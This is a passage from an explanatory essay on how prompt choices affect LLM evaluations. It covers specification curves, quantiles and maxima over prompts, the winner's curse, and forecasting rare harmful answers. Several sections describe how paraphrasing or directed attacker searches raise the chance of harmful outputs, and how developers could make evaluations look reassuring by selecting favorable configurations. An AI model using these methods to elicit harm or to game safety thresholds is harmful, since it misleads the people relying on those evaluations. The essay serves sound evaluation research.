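*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh, 2026) applies specification curves to the prompt itself. It studies social science research that uses LLMs as survey respondents. These researchers must choose a model, persona, framing, temperature and number of worked examples, and they often don't report their choices. Its method, Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, lists the defensible prompts, runs them, and calculates how much of the variance in the answers each choice explains.

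Crainic and colleagues built a multiverse of 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 US election survey. They tested whether simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction. The simulated groups did so in 95% of cases on two questions and 83% on the third, compared with a threshold of about 49% derived by permuting the data. On gun control, question framing explained 16.0% of the variance and model choice 6.5%. On the other questions, model choice mattered most.

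The answers were inaccurate even where the specifications agreed. On the well-posed questions, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real respondents. If every specification shares a bias, the curve will look robust even though its estimates are wrong.

Other prompt multiverses have given much less stable results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tests anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of models, framings and questions, the effect ranged from reversed to stronger than is usual in people. In *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, Cummins reexamined a published simulation of survey data under 66 configurations. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

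Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to false conclusions. Social scientists increasingly have LLMs label texts and then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several prompts, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one the original labels supported. A reasonable configuration picked at random gave the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the most capable models in the study, and half the time with small ones.

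Deliberately choosing the configuration can do far more damage. By selecting among the tested models and a few prompt paraphrases, a researcher could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. The researcher could also get a significant result in the wrong direction in 68.3% of the cases with a real difference.

Yet when Baumann and colleagues analysed what predicts a wrong conclusion, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. The strongest predictor was how close a result was to the significance threshold, and the error rate approached 70% for p-values near 0.05. Near that threshold, a small change in the labels can reverse a conclusion, just as a small change in success rate can move a model across a capability threshold. A low average influence of prompts is therefore little reassurance when a result is close to a threshold.

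Varying the prompt is more expensive than varying the analysis, because each new prompt requires new calls to the model, while Gringras could reanalyse stored responses as often as needed. Each added choice also multiplies the number of cells. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 cells, so a budget of 2,000 calls would allow about two calls per cell. Testers can therefore run a full grid only for the few choices they most suspect of affecting the results.

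### Compared with a random effect

If the testers treated the nine cells of the invented grid as a random sample, they would estimate a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A bell curve with those values puts about 23% of settings above the threshold, which happens to be very close to the actual two in nine. But the estimate omits the most useful fact, that both cells above the threshold combine the professional framing with the judge. Testers who know this can check whether the judge is too generous to long answers, and whether someone could misuse the model by claiming to be on a safety team.

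A multiverse analysis also makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Messing's prompt that failed to ask for a letter would badly distort a mixed-effects model, but on a specification curve it would be one labelled point at the far left.

The drawback is that the cells represent only themselves, because testers choose them, usually from what comes to mind. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) makes this point about prompt comparisons, which can identify only the best of a limited and arbitrary set that reflects the researcher's intuitions. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, explicitly decline to treat specifications as a random sample or to give their frequencies a probabilistic meaning. In the invented grid, "two in nine" is therefore a count of cells, and adding a standard error would not make it an estimate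 for untested prompts.

Averaging the cells or counting how many reach a threshold gives each cell equal weight, usually without anyone having decided that it should. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values in a multiverse as a possible first summary. They interpret the average as the p-value of a preregistered study that picked its conditions at random from the list, and think this is fair when all the options are plausible. But how likely each option is to be picked depends on how the list was drawn up. Six of the nine cells in the invented grid are multiple-choice, so an average over cells gives that format twice the weight of written answers, only because exact matching doesn't work on written answers. Baumann and colleagues' 31% depends on their list of configurations in the same way.

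Testers can move such a summary a long way without learning anything about the model:

| Cells included | Mean | Range | Cells at or above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine defensible cells | 46% | 16 points | 2 of 9 |
| All twelve, including exact matching of written answers | 39% | 44 points | 2 of 12 |
| The plain framing only | 43% | 5 points | 0 of 3 |
| The nine, plus two more professional framings with the same scores as the first | 48% | 16 points | 6 of 15 |

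Adding near-duplicates to the grid raises the share of cells above the threshold from 22% to 40%, while keeping only the plain framing hides the problem completely. A developer can therefore produce a reassuring multiverse analysis that still looks thorough by leaving out the options that give unfavorable results.

Saraceno and Calcagnì's averages give each specification an explicit weight, which other people can dispute more easily than an implicit one. Suppose a company knows that 70% of its users make plain requests, 20% ask exam questions and 10% mention a professional purpose, and that they all want written answers. With the judge's scores, the weighted success rate is 41.7%. Weights based on ordinary users would not suit a claim about misuse, though.

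The cells may also measure different things. Saraceno and Calcagnì require every specification to address the same target quantity, because otherwise the spread combines uncertainty about the answer with changes in the question. Choosing the right answer from a list is a different task from writing it unaided, and a model can sometimes choose correctly by guessing. If the developer set the 50% threshold for written answers, the relevant results are 40%, 43% and 51%, and the 56% from multiple choice is not directly comparable with that threshold.

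### Estimates or specifications

Linde and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over multiverse analysis to whether estimates are meaningful apart from the specifications that produced them. What they call the estimate-centric view holds that they are, so a reader can learn from the overall distribution of estimates or from the share of significant results. The specification-centric view holds that readers should always interpret an estimate together with the choices behind it.

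Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) provoked a dispute of this kind with a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications in political science. They counted how many results were significant, and in which direction, and concluded that findings in the field were not robust. Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of regression. The results became more stable once she filtered out most of those. In their reply, Ganslmeier and Vlandas stressed that their method lets researchers identify which assumptions matter most. Linde and colleagues consider this emphasis much closer to the specification-centric view.

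Reading the estimates alone works best when they nearly all agree. Rohrer had earlier used a specification curve to show that birth order makes little difference to narrow personality traits such as risk-taking, since the vast majority of specifications found no significant effect for almost every trait. When results are mixed, this reading encourages an "illusion of probability", in which the most common result seems the most likely to be true. In the invented grid, it would imply a 22% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, but adding a few redundant framings would raise that figure to 40%.

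Some researchers prefer a possibilistic reading, in which any result from a justified specification counts as possible, however rare. Duplicate specifications then make no difference, but a single bad one can widen the range enormously, as exact matching of written answers would here. The debate is then about which specifications to allow. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three data sets about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other made different choices, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link.

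For a capability evaluation, the specification-centric reading works better for framings, formats and scoring rules, because a developer can find out which of these conditions apply to the people it is worried about and can repair a faulty scoring rule. For paraphrases, the spread of the estimates is what matters, since no one can act on learning that a particular wording did best. As with framings alone, testers can combine the two methods by sampling several paraphrases within each cell of the grid. Rohrer and colleagues likewise think that the multiverse eventually leads to some kind of multilevel model, another name for a mixed-effects model.

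Suppose the testers use five paraphrases in each of the nine cells, with the usual standard deviation of 6.3 points between paraphrases. If this spread is about the same in every cell, they can estimate it from all 45 prompts instead of just five. Each cell's average then has a margin of error of about 5.7 points from the choice of paraphrases. An observed 40% for the plain written request is clearly below the threshold. With an observed 51% for the professional version, the true average could be anywhere from 45% to 57%, so the testers should spend their remaining calls on more paraphrases of that framing.

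## Quantiles and maxima over prompts

Even when a model's mean score is estimated precisely, the model can do much better with an unusually good prompt. If the testers in the hypothetical evaluation give each of fifty prompts its own 40 items, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a score of 40% has a 95% interval of 37% to 43%, entirely below the 50% threshold. Yet 5.7% of the prompts in the population would bring the model to 50% or higher. Testing more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't change that share, which depends on how much prompts differ.

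Quantiles describe the whole range of scores. The 95% quantile over prompts is the score that 95% of prompts do not exceed, and the 50% quantile is the median. If prompt effects follow a bell curve, the hypothetical evaluation has these quantiles:

| Quantile | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 29.6% | 35.7% | 40.0% | 44.3% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 54.7% |

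The model is below the threshold at the 90% quantile and above it at the 95% quantile, so a developer who wants to use a quantile should choose which one before seeing the results.

High quantiles are hard to estimate because few prompts fall in the tail. The best of ten random prompts belongs to the top 5% of the population only 40% of the time. Testers need 59 prompts to be 95% sure of having at least one from the top 5%. They can instead assume that scores across prompts follow a bell curve and add 1.645 standard deviations to the mean, but then the result depends on an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. With ten prompts, the interval given earlier for the standard deviation is 4.3 to 11.5 points, which puts the 95% quantile between 47% and 59%, even if the mean is exactly right.

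### A hundred templates for a few hundred calls

Running every test item with 100 prompts is usually too expensive. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, PromptEval, that runs a small share of the item-prompt pairs and predicts the results for the rest.

PromptEval spreads the calls evenly. Each new call goes to the prompt template with the fewest calls so far, paired with the least-used item. It then fits a model in which the chance of success depends on the template and the item:

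P(Yᵢᵥ = 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵥ − βᵢ))

Here θᵥ measures how well template v works and βᵢ how hard item i is. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. A template's estimated score is the average over all items of the observed result where the cell was run and the predicted probability where it was not. Sorting the estimated scores gives the quantiles. With 100 templates, the 95% quantile is the sixth-highest score.

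The gain comes from sharing information between templates. If testers spread 200 calls over 100 templates, each template gets two results, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. But the other templates' results indicate how hard those two items are, so two successes on hard items count for more than two on easy ones. PromptEval can also use features of the templates, such as punctuation or a numerical summary of the wording, so that results from one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

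Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the full table, including 15 open-weight models run with 100 templates on MMLU. About 200 calls, less than 1% of the table for a typical subject, were enough to estimate the median well, but the 5% and 95% quantiles needed more. Overall, the method gave accurate quantiles with as many calls as two to four ordinary single-prompt runs. In the full data, template choice made little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

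Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who knows nothing about prompting. Their MMLU templates don't support the first reading, because the templates differ mainly in formatting. The 95% quantile therefore describes a lucky choice of separators and spacing, but an expert might write instructions that no template in the pool contains.

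The estimates also apply only to the pool, not to the wider population of prompts. In the hypothetical evaluation, even if the 95% quantile for 100 randomly drawn prompts were known exactly, it would have a standard error of 1.3 points as an estimate for all prompts, compared with 0.8 points for the median. PromptEval's model has no item-by-prompt term. In the hypothetical evaluation, the item-by-prompt component is larger than the general prompt effect and would add noise when each template gets only a few calls.

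### How many prompts are enough?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide how many random variations of a prompt to run. It calls an evaluation reliable if its mean and variance over prompts are both within a chosen margin of the true values with a chosen probability. It suggests a margin of 0.01 (one percentage point, for the mean) and a probability of at least 90%.

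Testers first run one inexpensive reference model on 100 variations and treat its mean score as the true value. They then draw many smaller subsets from those 100 and find the smallest size at which 95% of the subsets have a mean within the margin of that value. Finally, they run every model on that number of variations.

Lior and colleagues applied this to five leading models of early 2025 on three benchmarks. The number of variations needed differed between benchmarks and between models on the same benchmark, so no single number suits every evaluation. The small Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variations as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that testers can use a small, cheap model to plan the test of a larger one.

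The recipe can understate the number of prompts needed, because it compares each subset with a set that contains it. In the hypothetical evaluation, with scores measured exactly, a subset of 61 prompts would pass the check, but testers would need about 154 to get equally close to the population mean. If they used all 100 prompts, the check would show no error.

The margin of 0.01 is also too loose for the variance. With success rates as proportions, the hypothetical evaluation has a prompt variance of 0.004, so even an estimate of zero would fall within the margin. Testers who care about good prompts should set a separate, much smaller margin for the variance. Even then, they can calculate the tail from the mean and variance only if they know the shape of the distribution.

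### A maximum needs a number of tries

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do often report the best score over the prompts they tried. If prompt effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best true score among K random prompts is

μ + κ(K) × σ

where κ(K) is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

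| Prompts tried | Expected best true score | Chance that at least one prompt reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 6% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 16% |
| 10 | 49.7% | 44% |
| 11 | 50.0% | 48% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.5% | Almost 100% |

The model is the same in every row, but the best of ten prompts scores just below the threshold on average, and the best of eleven scores just above it. If scores follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, so with enough tries the expected best score passes any threshold. "The maximum over prompts" is therefore an estimand only if the evaluator states the number of tries. The exception is a fixed list, such as the three prompts that a company actually uses, because its scores have a maximum.

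Repeated attempts at the same prompt also count as tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A report of a maximum should therefore state the number of prompts, the number of attempts, and whether the testers chose one prompt for the whole test or a different one for each item.

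### The best score is partly luck

The last table shows true scores, meaning the scores the prompts would get with unlimited test items. Measured scores contain noise, so picking the highest one tends to favour prompts that scored well by chance, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose the testers run each of ten prompts once on the same 20 items. Hard or easy items shift all ten scores together, so they do not affect which prompt scores highest. The scores differ because of the general prompt effect, with a variance of 0.004, and noise from interactions and single attempts, with a variance of (0.03 + 0.096)/20 = 0.0063.

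The measured scores therefore have a variance of 0.0103 between prompts, which is a standard deviation of 10.1 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will average 40 + 1.54 × 10.1, or about 56%. But only 39% of this variance (0.004/0.0103) reflects real differences between prompts, so the true score of the top-scoring prompt is on average only 39% as far above the mean of 40%, at about 46%.

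These testers would report that a prompt brings the model over the threshold when that prompt typically leaves it 4 points below. They would often have missed the best prompt as well, since the best of the ten has an expected true score of 49.7%. More items reduce both errors:

| Items per prompt | Best measured score of ten | That prompt's true score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.6% | 46.1% | 9.6 points |
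| 200 | 50.5% | 49.0% | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.7% | 0.2 points |

Testing more prompts makes the overstatement worse. With 100 prompts on 20 items, the best measured score would average 65%, while the true score of the prompt that achieved it would average 50%.

Testers can correct the average bias by shrinking the winner's score towards the average of all the prompts:

estimated true score = average of all prompts + reliability × (winner's score − average of all prompts)

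With the 39% reliability calculated above, a winner at 56% and an average of 40%, the estimate is 40 + 0.39 × 16, or about 46%. A mixed-effects model does the same thing through partial pooling. The estimate is still imprecise because the random selection of the 20 items shifts the average of all the prompts by about 8 points in either direction.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct for the winner's curse without assuming a bell curve. They studied leaderboards, which compare models instead of prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, found the winner on each draw, and measured how far its score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Of the 13 increases in the top score during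 2025, 7 were smaller than that. They also tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing winners on half of the tasks and checking them on the other half. It reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Testers could apply the same procedure to a table of prompts.

The simplest remedy is to run the winning prompt again on fresh items. The new score has no selection bias because the new items were not used to choose the prompt. With 200 fresh items, its standard error in the hypothetical evaluation would be 3.5 points. If the testers retest several top prompts and again report the best one, some of the bias returns.

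The retest measures only the prompt that the testers selected, which may be worse than others they tried, so a retest score of 46% does not show that all ten prompts are below the threshold. For a safety decision, the testers should also use the estimated spread across prompts to work out how well the best prompts are likely to do.

### Winner's curse in prompt searches

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias in automated prompt searches. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. After repeated rounds on the same 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points too high.

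The formula behind the shrinkage step predicted the average bias well in the first round of changes. With 16 items, the measured gains of the accepted instructions were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. In individual settings, the formula was off by several points. It also assumes fresh items, so it does not describe later rounds, in which an instruction accepted partly by luck is compared with others on the same items again.

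Retesting the first and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A small retest can therefore still put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. After a prompt search, the best candidate scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Much of that gap is probably real, because the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts, and a truly better prompt would exceed it without luck. When Zhang and colleagues chose the winner on half of the items and scored it on the other half, over repeated splits, the gap fell by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which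 is a better estimate of the selection bias.

### Best of 27 on Chatbot Arena

Before launching Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of the model on Chatbot Arena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A developer who does this can choose to publish only the highest-scoring version. In a simulation in the same paper, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

Messing calculated how much of such a gain could come from noise alone. He multiplied the expected maximum of 27 draws, about 2.0, by the standard deviation of the noise in a model's rating. Arena ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 56 points means winning about 58% of matches.

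| How the matches are scored | Gain from noise in his sample of 4,676 matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One LLM judge, one prompt | 56 Elo | 41 Elo |
| Three LLM judges, five prompts each | 32 Elo | 7 Elo |

The sample had a median of only 163 matches per model. The last column uses the median number of votes a model has when it launches on the live site. With that many votes, most of the luck in human voting averages out, but the error from relying on a single judge and prompt remains. A developer could try many combinations of judge and prompt and report the most favorable one.

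The real leaderboard uses human votes, so a company with 27 equally good versions would have gained only about 10 Elo from noise alone. Any larger gain would have had to come from real differences between the versions or from advantages the calculation leaves out. The 56-point figure describes a small leaderboard scored by one LLM, which is more like many in-house evaluations than the live Arena is.

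### Forecasting the tail

Testers who have run 1,000 prompts have to extrapolate to estimate the highest score among 100,000. They can do this without assuming a bell curve by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three general patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like, so testers can fit the pattern to the highest scores alone.

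Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this to harmful answers. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that the highest scores follow the pattern called Gumbel, which implies a straight line in the tail:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

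They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that 1 in n queries would exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If one query in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, then −log p (in base 10) has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for one query in 10,000 is then 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, or a probability of about 0.6%. For one query in 100,000, it is 1.69, or about 2%. Testers could make this forecast without having seen a query with a probability as high as 1%.

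Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

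The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, using their mean and standard deviation. It had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fit to the ten highest scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in a safety evaluation. The result is also a reason to distrust the 60.5% figure for the best of 1,000 prompts in the hypothetical evaluation, which comes from the same kind of bell curve.

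Two of their smaller experiments are closer to a threshold decision. In one, they sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers repeatedly instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and their average error was 17 percentage points. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under many different system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys the model). When no prompt in the evaluation had made the model choose the harmful option more than half the time, the average error was 14 percentage points. Errors of that size are acceptable for a warning that rare failures are likely, but too large to distinguish a score of 46% from one of 52%.

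The method also needs many prompts with precisely measured scores. Its smallest evaluation sets had 100 queries, so it cannot work for a test with ten prompts. In a capability test with 20 items per prompt, noise would raise the standard deviation between the prompts' scores from 6.3 to about 10 points. The ten highest measured scores would then include many that were high partly by chance, and the fitted line would be subject to the winner's curse.

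### Paraphrases and rare harmful answers

Most of Jones and colleagues' experiments used the probability of one particular sentence, because estimating the overall chance of a harmful answer can take thousands of samples per query. Angell and colleagues estimated this overall chance with importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling on their benchmarks. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

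They used it to measure the effect of ordinary rewording. An LLM wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the most harmful paraphrase. Because that paraphrase was selected for its high estimate, some of the increase could be luck. However, the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner when the researchers sampled the original model directly.

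These changes are far larger than the effects of paraphrasing on average accuracy. A model trained to refuse starts with a near-zero probability of complying, which can grow a thousandfold without noticeably changing an average score. So for rare behaviour, a small effect on the mean is not evidence of a small effect on the tail.

Angell and colleagues then put a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrased requests in an evaluation set and used it to predict the worst case in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The last column of the table of maxima uses the same formula. The predictions matched the results well, but the test was easy because almost every original request had paraphrases in both sets and the second set was only a little over twice as large as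 the first. The test does not show that the method would work for new kinds of request.

### When the search is directed

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This assumption is reasonable when many users word their requests independently, but it fails when someone uses each result to write the next prompt.

Suppose an attacker in the hypothetical evaluation tries ten random prompts and keeps the best, which has an expected true score of about 50%. The attacker then writes ten variations on it. If these also average 50% and vary by the usual 6.3 points, the best will score about 59%. The attacker has used 20 prompts, whereas random sampling would need more than 500 to do as well.

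Real searches may be less productive. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instructions, and the average rewrite made them worse. Those experiments used small models rewriting their own instructions, so the results are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve. Testers cannot use the spread over random prompts to determine how productive a search will be, because the spread contains no information about how well a search can build on its own successes.

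Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a directed search finds extreme failures but does not show how probable they are under any stated distribution of prompts. Their method searches in stages so that it can still estimate these probabilities. It samples prompts, keeps the most extreme fraction, generates more prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth, the prompts that survive three stages represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution.

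Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often 12 models give extremely long or repetitive answers. The prompts were strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical rule, unlike anything a user would normally type. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution that generated the prompts. The researchers therefore present the results as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of real-world frequency.

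For a directed search, Zhang and colleagues define a more suitable estimand, which is the expected score on fresh items of the prompt that a given search procedure returns with a given budget. Testers can estimate it by running the whole search several times and retesting each winning prompt on items the search never used. The result means little unless testers also report the budget, which has the same role as the number of tries for random prompts.

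## Oracle and deployable prompt selection

Most prompt searches select a single prompt for the whole test. But different prompts often succeed on different items, so picking the right prompt for each item would give a higher score than using any single prompt. Whether anyone can do that depends on what they know before seeing the answers.

### Four scores from one table

Suppose a model solves items 1 to 5 of a ten-item test with prompt A and items 4 to 9 with prompt B. In the table, 1 marks a success. For now, we assume that repeating a prompt always gives the same result.

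| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Better of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

If pᵢᵥ is the success rate of prompt v on item i, four different scores can summarize the table:

| Score | Definition | In the example |
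|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | Average of pᵢᵥ over all items and prompts | 55% |
| Best single prompt in hindsight | Average each prompt over the items, then take the highest average | 60% |
| Per-item oracle | Take the highest pᵢᵥ for each item, then average over the items | 90% |
| Deployable score | Average of pᵢᵥ over the items, with v chosen by a rule that ignores the test answers | Depends on the rule |

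The mean score over prompts is never higher than the best prompt's score, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The best prompt's score is in turn never higher than the oracle score, which averages the highest result that any prompt achieved on each item.

The mean equals the best single score only if all the prompts have the same overall score. The best single score equals the oracle score only if one prompt does at least as well as the others on every item.

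Some papers use "oracle" for the second score. For example, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, call the best single prompt for a data set the "optimal oracle prompt".

### Rules that do worse than the average prompt

A deployable rule can be as simple as using prompt A every time. If the testers had chosen A in advance, the model would have scored 50%, below the mean over prompts.

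Rules that pick a prompt for each item can do better or much worse. In the example, both prompts solve items 4 and 5, neither solves item 10, and exactly one solves each of the other seven. On those seven items, a rule that always picks the prompt that fails scores 20% overall, choosing at random averages 55%, and a rule that always picks the prompt that works reaches the oracle's 90%.

To beat prompt B's 60%, a rule has to choose correctly on more than four of those seven items. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) generalize this break-even point in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. A rule beats the best single option only if its error rate on the items where the choice matters is below the oracle gap (the oracle's score minus the best single option's) divided by the share of such items. Here the gap is 30 points and the choice matters on 70% of items, so the rule must be wrong on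 less than about 43% of those items.

A rule's accuracy also depends on what information it can use. Suppose items 1 to 5 are short and items 6 to 10 are long. A rule that uses A on short items and B on long ones solves 90% of them. But a rule that can use only whether an item's number is odd or even cannot solve more than 60%, because B does at least as well as A on both the odd and the even items.

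*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves the general ordering. It studies routers, programs that decide which model should answer a question, but the mathematics also applies to choosing between prompts. The best single option scores no higher than the best rule in a tested set, provided the set includes the rules that always choose the same option. That rule scores no higher than the best possible rule based on the available information, which in turn scores no higher than the oracle. A particular learned rule can do worse than the best single option.

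If the testers found the short-and-long pattern by studying the table, the rule's 90% is still a hindsight score. They would have to test the rule on new items to get a deployable score.

### What each score bounds

A deployable score shows that a level of performance is attainable. If a prompt the testers fixed in advance scores 52% on new items, other people can use it and expect about the same score, apart from sampling error. The score is not an upper bound on what a different prompt or selection rule could achieve.

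The oracle score is the upper limit for any method that picks one of the recorded outputs, such as a majority vote or a second model that reads all the answers. That limit is 90% in the example, because neither prompt solved item 10.

However, a third prompt might solve item 10, as might the same model with a search tool or further training. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) also excludes repair, in which a model rewrites a failed answer, because this creates an output outside the original set. If the oracle score is below a dangerous-capability threshold, the developer can therefore rule out reaching it by selecting among those outputs, but not by the other methods.

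The score of the best single prompt is an upper bound for anyone who must use one of the tested prompts throughout, such as a company with one fixed system prompt. The mean is the expected score of a prompt picked at random, so it is not a bound.

### How chance inflates the oracle

Models do not always repeat their results, and the oracle counts every lucky success. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example with ten models that works equally well with ten prompts. Suppose that each prompt has a 10% chance of solving an item, so testers have a 10% chance of success whichever one they choose. If they instead run all ten once and count the item as solved when any of them succeeds, they will count it as solved 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming that the attempts are independent.

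Such an oracle can put a model over a threshold even when the prompts are all equally good. Suppose a model, whatever the prompt, always solves 25% of the items, solves another 30% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its mean is 40%, as in the hypothetical evaluation. With ten prompts and one attempt each, at least one attempt succeeds on almost every item in the middle group. The recorded oracle is therefore 55%, above the 50% threshold, although the true oracle is 40%.

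More attempts reduce the error slowly. If the testers run each prompt 16 times and take the highest observed success rate for each item, the oracle in this example still averages about 46%. With 100 attempts per prompt, it averages about 42%.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *The Capability Frontier* that in simple cases this inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. They compared 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts per question, and found that the uncorrected oracle overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

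Some of the gap in their data was real. After correction, the oracle averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports similar evidence for nine models. When the researchers used the majority result from ten responses per question, the oracle stayed close to its single-response value of 82.7%. A gap between paraphrases is more likely to be due to luck, because paraphrases all go to the same model, while models from different companies can have different strengths.

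### Shuffling results to measure the luck

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested how much of an oracle gap could be due to chance. They trained five copies of a vision-language model on the same data, changing only the random seed, and had each copy answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it in at least 10% of its attempts, meaning at least two of the 16. Choosing the best copy for each problem gave coverage 11.3 percentage points higher than the best single copy's.

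They then pooled the 80 results for each problem and reassigned them at random, 16 to each copy. This preserved the difficulty of each problem but removed any real difference between the copies. Over 2,000 shuffles, the gap averaged 0.096, most of the original 0.113. A gap at least as large as the original appeared in 7.4% of shuffles, so the original gap was not significant at the 5% level.

The gap fell to 0.020 when the researchers chose the copies using half of the responses and scored them on the other half. With 64 new responses per copy, the gap was 0.058, compared with 0.047 after shuffling. A modest real advantage is still possible, because the test detected a true gap of about 0.05 only half the time in simulations with 16 responses.

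The choice in this experiment was between model policies (the trained copies), so the size of the gap cannot be applied to prompts. Testers can still apply the method to prompts by pooling each item's results and randomly reassigning them among the prompts.

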